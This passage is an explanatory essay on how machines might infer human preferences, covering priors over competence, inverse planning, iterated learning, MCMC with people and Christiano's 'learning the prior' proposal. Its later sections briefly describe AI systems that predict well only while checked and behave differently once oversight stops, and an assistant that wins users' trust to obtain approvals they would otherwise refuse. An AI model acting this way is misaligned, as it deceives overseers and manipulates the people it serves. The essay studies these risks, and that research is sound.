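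Kemp and colleagues described the same threat of infinite regress. They recommended adding levels until the knowledge at the top is so simple or general that a learner could plausibly be born with it. In their own model, changing the hyperprior made little difference to the results.

For marbles and written characters, then, the difficulty shrinks as it moves up a level, because the data can settle most of what the designer leaves open. The learner sees the colour of each marble, and each of Baxter's training examples comes with the correct answer. A machine that watches people never observes their preferences this directly.

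### Two populations that behave identically

Suppose a share a of people are competent, meaning that they choose the dish they want, while everyone else chooses the other dish. A share g of people want cake rather than salad, and competence has no connection with taste. The share who choose cake is then

ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

If 90 per cent of people are competent and 80 per cent want cake, 74 per cent choose cake. The same share choose it if 10 per cent are competent and 20 per cent want it, or if everyone is competent and 74 per cent want it. Many other combinations also give 74 per cent.

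A hierarchical learner can do better by watching the same people make another kind of choice. Suppose 70 per cent want coffee rather than tea, wanting coffee is unrelated to wanting cake, and the people who are competent about food are also competent about drinks. If 90 per cent of people are competent, 66 per cent choose coffee and 51 per cent choose both cake and coffee. Only 49 per cent would choose both if the two choices were unrelated. From this small excess, the learner can work out that either 90 or 10 per cent of people are competent, but it still cannot tell whether nearly everyone gets what they want or nearly everyone gets the opposite.

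The machine could also ask people whether they want cake. Let r be the probability that someone tells the truth, and assume that lying is independent of taste and competence. If r is 95 per cent in the population where most people are competent, 77 per cent say they want cake. Given only that r is above one half, the machine can infer from this figure that most people want cake. Since most people also choose it, most people must be competent, which rules out the reversed population.

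If r is unknown, the ambiguity returns, because the learner has to consider the possibility that people usually say the opposite of what they want.

| | Most people competent | Most people incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the dish they want | 90% | 10% |
| Want cake | 80% | 20% |
| Tell the truth about what they want | 95% | 5% |
| Choose cake | 74% | 74% |
| Say they want cake | 77% | 77% |
| Choose cake and say they want it | 68.5% | 68.5% |

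The learner can observe only the last three rows. Adding smiles to the data would not help if the learner also had to consider people who smile when they are disappointed. But it needs to know the direction of only one of these signals. If it knows that people usually tell the truth, it can work out that their choices and smiles are usually reliable too, and how reliable each signal is.

### Where the regress ends

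We could try to avoid making this assumption by giving the learner a hyperprior. Suppose it considers two priors. One gives the population of competent people a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 10 per cent. The learner puts three quarters of its weight on the first and one quarter on the second. Its overall probability for the competent population is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

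Both populations produce the same data, so this probability stays at 0.7 no matter how many people the learner watches. The weights on the two priors do not change either. Adding another level, with several hyperpriors, would only produce another weighted average.

The regress ends because any number of levels is equivalent to a single set of prior probabilities that the learner has before it sees any data. Evolution supplied these probabilities in people, but a machine has to get them from its designers or from a process they chose.

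So the claim that learning the prior only moves the difficulty elsewhere is partly wrong. Data can supply much of the preference prior, including how common various wants are and how often people fail to act on them. The learner still needs a normative assumption about which signals count as evidence for a want rather than against it. In the cake example, this assumption reduces to a single yes-or-no question because the example treats people as equally competent at everything. If someone can be competent about cake and incompetent about heroin, the learner needs at least one signal it can trust in both cases.

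### A network that predicted well and learned nothing about wants

Designers can also supply the missing assumption as extra information about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of doing this. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But an observer who knows nothing about how people plan cannot rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

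Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as the planner instead of writing down the student's bias. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network has learned how people plan, a computer can adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches the one a person followed. The method assumes that people plan the same way in similar environments.

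The study simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or were over- or underconfident about where their next step would take them. Adding a noisy version of each made twelve kinds of people, and the network received 8,000 policies from each kind.

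In one version of the experiment, the researchers revealed the true reward for 7,000 of the policies, and the network had to infer it for the rest. In the second, they revealed no rewards but first trained the network to imitate perfect planners. The network then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the observed behaviour. The third version was the same as the second but without the initial training. The researchers compared all three with networks that kept a fixed assumption about how people plan.

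| What the researchers supplied | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards for some tasks | 89.5% | 60% |
| Initial training on perfect planners, then adjustment | 86.4% | 61% |
| Fixed assumption of Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Fixed assumption of perfect planning | 67.0% | 59% |
| Neither true rewards nor initial training | 2.6% | 69% |

The middle column shows the share of the maximum possible reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the network predicted people's actions on new grids with the walls moved. Both are averages over the twelve kinds of people.

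The network that had neither form of help predicted behaviour best, so a developer choosing by predictions would have picked it. Yet it learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Its planner and rewards worked well together, but the rewards were useless with a different planner.

The researchers combined an assumption with data. They first trained the network on perfect planners, so that it started close to assuming that people plan perfectly, and then let the data correct it. For noisy people without any other bias, a fixed assumption of perfect planning yielded 8.5 per cent of the possible reward. Letting the network adjust raised this to 91.3 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann called an approach of this kind a promising first try.

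Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about their results. When people planned perfectly, an exact planning formula recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the networks that learned how people plan recovered less than 90 per cent. They concluded that replacing exact planning with a network lost more than learning people's biases gained. That loss came from the limits of the small networks of 2019, and better ones might remove it. But better networks would not help the version without extra information, because predictive accuracy was not its problem.

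### Tasks with a known reward

Known rewards reveal people's competence directly. Suppose the machine's designers ask a thousand people to fetch cake, whatever they would prefer to eat, and 900 do. If 90 per cent are also competent when choosing for themselves, and 74 per cent choose cake, the machine can infer that 80 per cent want it.

This method assumes that people adopt the goal they are given and that they make the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, because people may have special tricks for particular tasks. If only 75 per cent of people are competent when they choose for themselves, the share who want cake is really 98 per cent. That error would do little harm, since most people want cake either way. But if most people fail to choose what they want in some area, perhaps because they are addicted to something, the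 machine would infer the opposite of what the majority wants.

Designers can also learn the other part of the preference prior, which covers how likely different rewards are. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with demonstrations of many household tasks in a simulated home, such as walking to a cup or carrying it to the bedroom. Their method searches for a starting reward function that a few small adjustments can turn into a good one for a new task. It tests a starting function by adjusting it to fit some demonstrations of a task, then checking how well the result explains other demonstrations of the same task.

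After training on 1,004 tasks, the learner saw five demonstrations of each new task. Agents that followed its inferred rewards succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for a learner that started from scratch. In houses that had not appeared in training, the figures were 82.6 and 76.5 per cent. A learner that averaged over the training tasks without preparing for later adjustment did worse than the one that started from scratch.

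Xu and colleagues fixed the planner in advance, however, by assuming that demonstrators are noisily rational. They also assumed that new tasks resemble the old ones. If all the demonstrators shared a bad habit, the method would learn it as something people commonly want. The learned prior helped mainly when data were scarce. In a simpler test with small game maps, a learner that started from scratch caught up after about twenty demonstrations.

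Xu and colleagues suggest that people infer each other's goals easily because they have built up strong priors over many years. Armstrong credits evolution instead. Both can be right, since experience can teach people which goals are common if they already know how to infer goals from behaviour.

### Reading the brain without labels

A machine that could examine people's brains would not have to rely on behaviour, but it would still lack labels, as in the poker example. Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge it might have about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds what the parts of the algorithm are for, including which parts contain beliefs and which contain preferences.

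Armstrong uses a simple diagram to show why the labels matter. Observations feed into an agent's knowledge, its knowledge affects its preferences, and the two together determine its actions. If the labels were erased, someone relabeling the diagram could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" without changing its shape. They could also shrink both to little more than connecting wires and label everything else "chooses actions". The agent would then have hardly any preferences, much like the indifferent planner with a reward of zero.

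Simplicity helps to infer an algorithm from behaviour, because it excludes useless parts, but Armstrong argues that it is a poor guide to labelling the algorithm. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of hockey teams, which switch ends between periods. A description of the game is shorter if it separates what each team wants from how it plays, because only the goal has to change when the teams switch. Armstrong replied that this separation comes easily to people, who have a theory of mind, but might not be simple for an agent without one. He agreed that the question was worth testing. The example counts against descriptions in which teams want nothing, but not against one in which both teams want to concede goals and always fail, because that description would need just as small a change at each switch.

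More assumptions about preferences would narrow the choice of labels. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and someone who is red-faced and shouting is usually angry. Someone has to add these judgements about people, and they may fail for unusual minds.

Another commenter compared values to the files on a computer. Someone could simulate every particle in a computer without mentioning files, so an argument like Armstrong's would seem to prove that computers have no files. Yet a rough definition, such as "the files are what you see when you click on the file viewer", is enough to find them. The comparison makes it plausible that a rough assumption could also be enough to find values. But engineers built the file viewer to show files, and the closest equivalent for values is people's own judgement.

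### Asking people to judge

People can state their judgements directly, for example by marking one purchase as something the buyer wanted and another as a mistake. Armstrong argues that a machine needs at least some judgements of this kind, and can then extend them to unmarked cases. This assumes that the judgements are right more often than wrong, as the cake example assumes for self-reports. It also assumes that the machine interprets "wanted" and "mistake" correctly.

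Such judgements are plentiful. Psychologists collect them in experiments and can measure people's priors, and the text that language models learn from is full of them. Armstrong most hopes to make the psychology literature usable by machines, since it contains a vast number of statements about what is and isn't a bias. A machine cannot use these statements until it has enough assumptions to interpret them. He guesses that "the first 2%" of the work may be the hardest and the rest may then be easy. Elsewhere he has written that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

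The cake example gives this hope some support, because one trusted signal was enough to calibrate all the others. But that worked only because errors in people's choices and reports were independent. Suppose that three in ten people would be happier with salad but have convinced themselves otherwise, so they both choose cake and say they want it. Everyone else chooses what they want and reports it truthfully. Choices and reports now always agree, so the learner concludes that both are perfectly reliable, and it is wrong about three people in ten. Psychologists know a good deal about self-deception, but a machine could use their findings only if it gave more weight to their judgement than to what self-deceived people say about themselves.

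## Can people's own priors be measured, and do people share one?

Few people could write down their own priors about what others want, but psychologists can work them out from people's answers. If we know what evidence someone had and what they concluded from it, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate what they believed beforehand.

### Working back from an answer

Suppose Ben comes to a fork in a corridor, with a café to the left and a bookshop to the right, and turns left. An observer expects a left turn from 88 per cent of people who want the café and 12 per cent of those who want the bookshop. If the observer considered both goals equally likely beforehand, they now think there is an 88 per cent chance that Ben wants the café. If they say 65 per cent instead, they must have given the café a 20 per cent chance before he turned.

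An answer of 65 per cent could also come from an observer who started at 50 per cent but thinks people are careless about their routes. A second fork separates the two explanations. If Ben turns towards the café again, the observer who started at 20 per cent moves to 93 per cent, while the one who expects carelessness moves only to 77 per cent. A psychologist can therefore measure observers' beliefs about people's goals and about their reliability, although the observers could not learn both from Ben's behaviour alone. This works because the psychologist chooses the evidence and hears the observers' conclusions, but it assumes that they report those conclusions honestly and reason roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

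In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this approach, which they called inverse planning. People watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where each was heading. The researchers compared these judgements with those of several Bayesian learners. All the learners assumed that the figures planned roughly rationally, but they had different priors over goals. For example, under one prior a figure kept the same goal throughout, and under another it could change goals on the way. Learners of this kind predicted people's judgements well, though people seemed to use different priors over goals in different tasks.

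Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people use a "naive utility calculus" from early childhood, meaning that they assume others weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost

Suppose there is an apple on the table and an orange on a high shelf, and fetching the orange takes 3 units of effort. Someone who fetches the orange must value it at least 3 units more than the apple. Someone who takes the apple may still prefer the orange by up to 3 units, but an observer who ignored the shelf would conclude that this person prefers apples. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reviewed studies in which children and adults took effort into account in this way, and used it to judge who was competent or friendly.

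This research supports the idea that people share at least one normative assumption, which is that others pursue what they want fairly competently. That assumption is enough to reject the reversed explanation, in which Ben hates cafés and always takes the wrong turn. But the experiments compare a model's judgements with people's, so they can't show whether either is correct, because an animated figure has no wants. Simple mazes also leave little room for systematic mistakes, though people can reason about such mistakes too, as they did about Alice and the doughnut shop.

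### A chain of learners forgets the data

Comparing candidate priors works only if the researcher thinks of the right candidates, but iterated learning doesn't require a list of candidates. Each person in a chain learns from what the previous person produced, then produces something for the next person to learn from. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions, what the chain produces ends up reflecting only the prior its members share.

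Suppose Anna has received a present, and people in a chain tell one another whether they think she liked it. Each person hears one remark from the previous person, decides what to believe, and makes a remark to the next. A remark matches the speaker's belief 80 per cent of the time. Before hearing anything, everyone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she liked it.

Someone who hears that Anna liked the present raises this probability to 90 per cent, and someone who hears that she disliked it lowers it to 37 per cent:

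P(liked | "liked") = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

P(liked | "disliked") = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample from their posterior. In this example, such a learner who hears that Anna liked the present has a 90 per cent chance of believing it and a 10 per cent chance of believing the opposite. If the previous person thinks Anna liked the present, the next one will think so too with probability 0.796. If the previous person thinks she disliked it, the next one will think she liked it with probability 0.475. Let x be the long-run share of people who believe she liked it. This share must stay the same from one person to the next, so

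x = 0.796x + 0.475(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.7, the prior. What Anna really thought of the present has no effect on this result. Her reaction influenced only the start of the chain, while the prior influenced every step.

The result changes if people always choose the more probable hypothesis. With remarks that are right 80 per cent of the time, each person believes what they hear, because even "disliked" is strong enough to outweigh the prior. Errors in both directions are then equally common, and the chain settles at 50 per cent. The same would happen with any prior between 50 and 80 per cent, so the researcher could not tell which of these priors people had. If remarks are right only 60 per cent of the time, they are too weak to outweigh the prior, and everyone after the first person believes that Anna liked the present.

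The table follows chains in which the first person is sure that she disliked it.

| How people choose, and how often remarks are right | 1st person | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior, 80% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sample from the posterior, 60% | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Choose the more probable, 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
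| Choose the more probable, 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each number is the probability that the person believes Anna liked the present.

As evidence that people sample, Griffiths and Kalish cite probability matching, a common finding that people who think an option is 70 per cent likely to be right often choose it about 70 per cent of the time. Sampling alone is not enough for the chain to reach the prior. If remarks were always right, every person would believe what the first one believed.

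In a laboratory test with 288 psychology students, the researchers already knew roughly what prior to expect. Each student saw blue bars of different widths and learned how tall a red bar should be for each one. The student then gave heights for another set of blue bars without feedback, and these answers became the next student's training examples. The students formed 32 chains of nine. For the first student in each chain, the widths and heights followed a rising straight line, a falling straight line or a U-shaped curve, or were paired at random.

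Earlier experiments had shown that people find rising lines easiest to learn, and 28 of the 32 chains ended with one. Three ended with a falling line and one had not settled. This is good evidence that people favour rising lines, but it gives only a rough estimate of the prior probability they assign to them. About 88 per cent of the chains ended with a rising line, but with so few chains, the margin of error is about eleven points either way. Two of the three chains that ended with a falling line had also started with one, so they may not have run long enough for the starting point to stop affecting the result.

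Griffiths and Kalish also warn against treating a prior measured this way as innate. The measured prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, such as previous experience and the limits of working memory. A motive that people find hard to remember might disappear from a chain even if they consider it common.

### Letting people do one step of an algorithm

Another method only requires people to choose between two things. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that sample from a probability distribution by proposing small random changes and accepting or rejecting each one. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths let a person decide whether to accept each change. A computer shows the current object beside a slightly altered one and asks which belongs to a category, such as giraffes. The chosen object becomes the current one, and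 the computer alters it again.

The method assumes that people choose the new object with probability

p(new) / (p(new) + p(current))

where p is how probable the person thinks the object is within the category. Suppose someone thinks that fish from a fish farm are three times as likely to be 4 cm tall as 5 cm tall. Asked which of two such fish came from the farm, they pick the 4 cm one three times in four. A chain that moved only between these two sizes would spend three quarters of its time at 4 cm, so the time it spends at each size shows how probable the person finds it.

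Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on beliefs they had taught people themselves. People learned to distinguish ocean fish, which could be any height within a range, from farmed fish, whose heights clustered around an average of 3.66 cm for some groups and 4.72 cm for others. They then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. Of the 50 people recruited, the researchers excluded one who did not finish, one whose chain reached the edge of the possible range, and eight whose chains had not converged. For the remaining 40, estimates from the chains matched the averages well but overstated how much the heights varied.

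Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people may have misperceived the heights or chosen less consistently than the formula assumes. They allow for more or less consistent choices by raising each probability to a power γ. If γ is 2, someone who thinks one option is three times as probable as another will choose it nine times as often. A researcher who assumed that γ was 1 would conclude that the person was much more confident than they were. As in the cake example, choices show which option a person favors as long as γ is positive, but not how strongly they favor it.

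The researchers also used the method on beliefs that people had formed outside the laboratory. People chose between stick figures that varied in nine ways, and the chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs moved to different regions of the space of possible figures. The average figure for each animal resembled that animal. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, say that the method could also measure subjective probabilities and the utilities behind people's choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, apply it to language models.

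These two uses differ for a preference prior. A chain of choices between meals would show which meals people tend to choose, but we could treat those as the meals they want only if we assumed they choose well. To measure the human prior, a researcher would instead describe two guests at a party and ask people which one is more likely to want to leave. Changing one detail at a time would show how people imagine a guest who wants to leave. The answers would describe people's beliefs about guests, and those beliefs may be wrong.

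### Chains of people who disagree

The theorem about iterated learning assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior. *When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) argues that this assumption is often unreasonable. In its simulations, when priors differ, the people with the most extreme priors distort the result.

For example, suppose remarks about Anna are now right 95 per cent of the time, and everyone who passes on news about her samples from their posterior. Before hearing anything, four in five people think there is a 40 per cent chance that she liked the present, and the rest are 99 per cent sure that she did. The average of these priors is 52 per cent, but the chain settles at 71 per cent. This is because the moderate people mostly repeat what they hear, while the others usually go on believing that Anna liked the present even when they hear otherwise. A researcher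 who saw only the end of the chain would conclude that people expect presents to please, although four in five lean the other way.

A chain cannot show that people share a prior, because the method assumes that they do. One solution is to run a separate chain for each person. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish explain in *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method* that a participant's answers can determine what the same participant sees next. Each chain then measures one person's prior, and the researcher can compare the priors. This assumes that people don't simply remember their earlier answers, and that their priors don't change during the experiment.

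### Differences between cultures, people and occasions

Armstrong and Mindermann collect several findings that suggest people's assumptions about rationality differ. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that, when explaining the same behaviour, Americans referred more often to personality and Indians to circumstances. She attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in what people knew or how well they could reason.

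Such a difference can change what a machine infers. Suppose a colleague misses a deadline. Someone who explains behavior by personality may conclude that she didn't care about the work, which is a claim about her reward function. Someone who explains it by circumstances may think she cared but something got in her way. A machine with the first prior might reassign the work, while one with the second might offer her help.

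People within one culture also disagree. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied this in 1974 with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In its best-known version, the first choice is between a certain million dollars and a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the 10 per cent chance of five million in the second. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice, because the second choice is the same as the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options.

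Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. When the researchers argued for one of the views, some participants changed their minds. A machine that watches someone choose this combination has to decide whether the person made a mistake or values certainty for its own sake. If it asks the person, the answer may depend on which arguments they have heard.

Even smaller influences can change people's accounts of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig in which the order of the questions affected the answers. They also cite evidence that people tend to overlook their own biases.

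None of these studies measured a Bayesian prior, and people with the same prior can give different answers if they have seen different evidence or understood the question differently. Those differences don't easily explain Miller's findings or the Allais paradox, though, because people were judging the same behaviour or the same gambles. The disagreements are about how to divide behaviour into wants, mistakes and circumstances, and they are no evidence that anyone thinks others usually want the opposite of what they choose. Most plausibly, people share a rough assumption that others are competent but differ about much of the detail. The shared assumption fits Armstrong's idea that evolution gave people similar empathy modules.

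### Should a machine adopt the human prior?

The best argument for adopting the human prior is that we have no other standard for correctly inferring what someone wants. A machine that rejected all human judgement would have no reason to prefer the explanation people would call correct. A machine with the human prior would also be easier to correct, because people could follow its reasoning.

However, the human prior contains errors. Suppose people assume that 60 per cent of colleagues who miss a deadline didn't care about the work, when the true figure is 20 per cent. A machine that copied this prior would conclude that most late colleagues didn't care, although four in five did. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, raise a similar concern that biases in learning and memory can distort what people pass on about technology and so hold back progress.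 People can see that a tool is bad when they try it, but they may never find out that they were wrong about what a colleague wanted.

To find the true figure of 20 per cent, however, someone would have to ask the colleagues or look for signs that they had tried to finish on time. Either method relies on another part of the human prior: the assumption that people are usually honest about such things, or that effort is a sign of caring. The example therefore gives us a reason to correct one part of the human prior using the rest, but not a way to do without the prior altogether. A machine could start with the measured prior and revise the parts that conflict with assumptions people trust more, provided people agree which assumptions those are.

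Unfamiliar situations are a harder problem, because people formed their expectations about one another in a world that powerful AI systems may change. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of an assistant that must ask for consent before doing anything important. A person's explicit approval seems to be enough at first. Once the assistant has become part of their daily life and won their trust, partly because trusting users are easier to help, they may approve things they would have refused without the relationship. People ordinarily take freely given approval as evidence of what someone wants, but that prior developed among people who could not adjust their personalities to win over each listener.

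Spizzirri concludes that any fixed description of values will eventually fail in this way, and that a system's values must stay open to revision. That seems right about consent, but observing more behaviour would not be enough to make the revision, because the person says yes whether the assistant has served them or manipulated them. Someone has to judge which has happened in the new situation, and people may disagree about that before they have much experience of it.

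### Whose prior?

Anyone who uses the human prior must also decide which humans to measure. The bar experiment used psychology students at one American university, and Sanborn and Griffiths recruited from a university community through a newspaper advertisement. The choice of participants matters little for judging the heights of fish, but it could matter a great deal for judging why someone missed a deadline.

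Averaging people's priors doesn't avoid the choice, because the average depends on how many people researchers recruit from each group. In the earlier example in which unwanted cake was worth −10, a machine should serve cake only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that the person wants it. Suppose one group is 95 per cent sure that someone who keeps choosing cake wants it, while another is 80 per cent sure. If researchers recruit equal numbers from both, the average is 87.5 per cent and the machine serves salad. If they recruit three people from the more confident group for every one from the other, the average is just over 91 per cent and the machine serves cake.

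Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values. They add that researchers barely address whose values a system should follow. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned requires saying for whom, to what degree and with what trade-offs. Developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects often want different things, so LaCroix thinks the choice between them should be made by institutions that those people can challenge. A prior about what people want raises the same issue, because it determines whose account of a person's behaviour the machine uses.

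A machine could instead interpret each person using that person's own prior. This would respect differences between cultures, and running separate chains for each person might measure those priors. But someone who denies having an addiction would then decide whether they have one. This approach also would not help much when two people disagree about a third, such as a parent and a teacher who both say they know what a child really wants.

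## Can a model be trained to generalise from human judgements of plausibility?

Experiments with chains of learners measure the human prior one small piece at a time. In *Learning the prior*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to use much more of it. A computer would search for background assumptions that explain a large body of data, and people would judge how plausible those assumptions are, apart from how well they explain the data.

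The proposal is about beliefs in general. A learner has a dataset D of questions with known answers and must answer a different set of questions, D\*. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the last few years and D\* contains questions about the coming years.

The proposal covers preferences because D\* could include the question "what does this person want?" Suppose D records what thousands of people chose to eat. We cannot tell from these records whether people usually choose the dish they want or the dish they don't want. But if human judges give the first assumption a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.0001, they favour the first by 5,000 to one. The normative assumption needed to infer preferences from behaviour would then come from human judgement.

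### Why a network's own prior may be unsafe

A neural network in effect already has a prior, because its design and training make it more likely to fit some functions than others. Christiano points out that this prior depends on technical details, such as whether training favours small parameters or functions that are easy to find. None of these tendencies comes close to what a careful person would believe after studying D. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they may generalise in ways that people would not endorse.

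In a companion post, Christiano argued that this is a safety problem as well as an inefficiency. Developers can train a system only on questions whose answers someone can check. On those questions, a system that gives true answers may score no better than one that gives whatever answers look best to the people checking. Becker-Kahn (2022) sets out the argument in *Notes on Learning the Prior* and explains why training might favour the second system. That system deals only with information that people can verify, so it may be simpler.

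This could give an advantage to systems with easily measured goals. Suppose one investment system aims to raise an account balance and another aims to improve its clients' lives. Anyone can check a balance, so the first system can learn what it needs from questions with checkable answers. The second also has to distinguish real improvements in a client's life from apparent ones, and a network's prior may generalise badly on that question.

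Christiano also worries about systems that predict well only as a means to some other goal. A system with almost any goal has a reason to give good predictions while people are checking them, but it may behave quite differently once they stop.

To show how a learner could end up with such a system, he imagines a wasteful programming language in which every character must be repeated ten times. A program of 10,000 characters would then take 100,000. But the program could start by setting up a better language, which might take 500 characters, or 5,000 with the repetition. The main program could then be written in the better language, for a total of 15,000 characters. A simplicity prior built on the wasteful language would strongly favour this shorter version.

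Christiano thinks a reasoning agent could play the same role as the better language. The agent could predict better than a crude prior does by reasoning about which worlds are likely, so the learner might settle on a hypothesis that contains an agent with its own goals. The agent would have no such advantage if the learner started with a good enough prior.

He admits it is unclear how serious these problems are in practice. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture about sensible pairs, the argument depends on complexity comparisons that nobody has made. But a network's prior can also cause ordinary errors that involve no hidden agents, and Christiano's method should help with those too.

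### Notes that people can judge

Christiano builds up the method from simple cases. If D is small, a person can read all of it, learn what they can and answer the questions in D\*. If D\* has too many questions for people to answer, they can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate them on the rest. The difficult case is when D has billions of examples, more than anyone could read.

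For this case Christiano introduces Z, a few pages of background notes. Z might contain rules for extrapolating trends, assumptions about how the world works and estimates of important quantities. The notes can express uncertainty, for example by putting the number of people each patient infects somewhere between two and three. People make two kinds of judgement about Z:

- Prior(Z) is how probable they find the notes before looking at the data.
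- P(y | x, Z) is how probable they find the answer y to the question x if they take the notes as given.

A network, f, learns to imitate the judgements P(y | x, Z), so that a computer can test a version of Z without asking people about every example. The computer then searches for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the examples in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the likelihood coming from people's predictions. Because the search keeps changing Z, developers have to keep collecting judgements about the latest version and retraining f on them. When the search ends, people use the winning notes to answer a sample of questions from D\*, and f learns to answer the rest.

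Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. People may also find it easier to compare two sets of notes than to assign a probability to one, and the search needs only comparisons.

People are poor at judging the probability of even simple claims, which is one reason science relies on experiments. For most subjects this does little harm, because the data in D can correct the errors. People could also adopt a network's prior on some subject if they came to think it was better than their own. Neither remedy helps with the assumption that people usually choose what they want, which data cannot test.

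### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes (2021), who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, called it imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* illustrates it with photographs of dogs. The people labelling the photographs know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. D contains labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be on snow. D\* contains unlabelled photographs, some of which show huskies on grass.

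A network trained on D may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. It would then miss the huskies on grass. In Barnes's version of the method, Z is a set of written instructions for recognising each breed. People who have never heard of huskies still expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog and not on the ground beneath it. They therefore find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" more plausible than "if there is snow, it is a husky". Barnes assumes that both rules fit D equally well, in which case this judgement decides between them.

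The outcome is less certain if the snow rule fits slightly better, which could easily happen because snow is easier to recognise than a likeness to a wolf. Suppose people give the snow rule a prior probability of 0.001 and the wolf rule 0.2. The ratio is 200, so the wolf rule starts 5.3 nats ahead (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Labellers who follow the wolf rule give the correct label a probability of 90 per cent, while those who follow the snow rule give it 95.6 per cent, so the snow rule gains 0.06 nats per photograph.

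| Instructions | log Prior(Z) | Fit to 100 photographs | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large and wolf-like" | −1.6 | −10.5 | −12.1 |
| "Snow means husky" | −6.9 | −4.5 | −11.4 |

After 100 photographs the snow rule has gained 6 nats, which is enough to outweigh the prior. It took the lead at about the 89th photograph, and would have done so at about the 127th if people had found it ten times less plausible. More photographs of the same kind make the problem worse, because the snow rule's advantage in fit keeps growing while the prior's contribution stays fixed. The human prior can therefore affect the outcome only when the rules fit D almost equally well.

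Part of the trouble comes from choosing only the most probable rule. The snow rule's final lead of 0.7 nats means odds of only about two to one. A Bayesian who kept both rules would still give a wolf-like dog on grass roughly a 30 per cent chance of being a husky, while someone using only the snow rule would give it almost none. Christiano says he wants Z to represent a full posterior, but Becker-Kahn finds that every concrete description of the method amounts to choosing the most probable Z.

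In the meals example, a larger D should not weaken the human prior, because both accounts of what people want predict the same choices. But the score depends on how well people predict with each account, which depends partly on how easy the account is to use. Someone who assumes that people want whatever they choose can predict an addict's next choice from the last one. Someone with more accurate notes about addiction may apply them clumsily and predict slightly worse. On a large dataset, the cruder account could score higher even if people find it much less plausible.

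### "The same problem at one remove"

ESRogs, a reader of Christiano's post, asked whether the method leaves "the same problem at one remove". The network f also has a strange prior, which affects how it predicts what people would answer. Learning a prior from data raised a similar worry about hyperpriors.

Christiano replied that f never has to generalise to a new kind of question. Developers can draw as many random questions from D\* as they like, ask people to answer them, and train f on the answers. The remaining questions come from the same distribution, and he thinks neural networks do well in that case. Another reader, Nisan, said that people apply the lessons from D to D\*, and the network only extends their answers to the rest of D\*. In Barnes's example, f would learn from people's labels for huskies on grass before it had to label any itself.

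Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that f itself might store facts about D, so that this knowledge would no longer be in the notes, where people could judge it. Christiano answered that this would not increase f's reward, because f is trained to predict what a person with the notes would answer, even if that answer is wrong.

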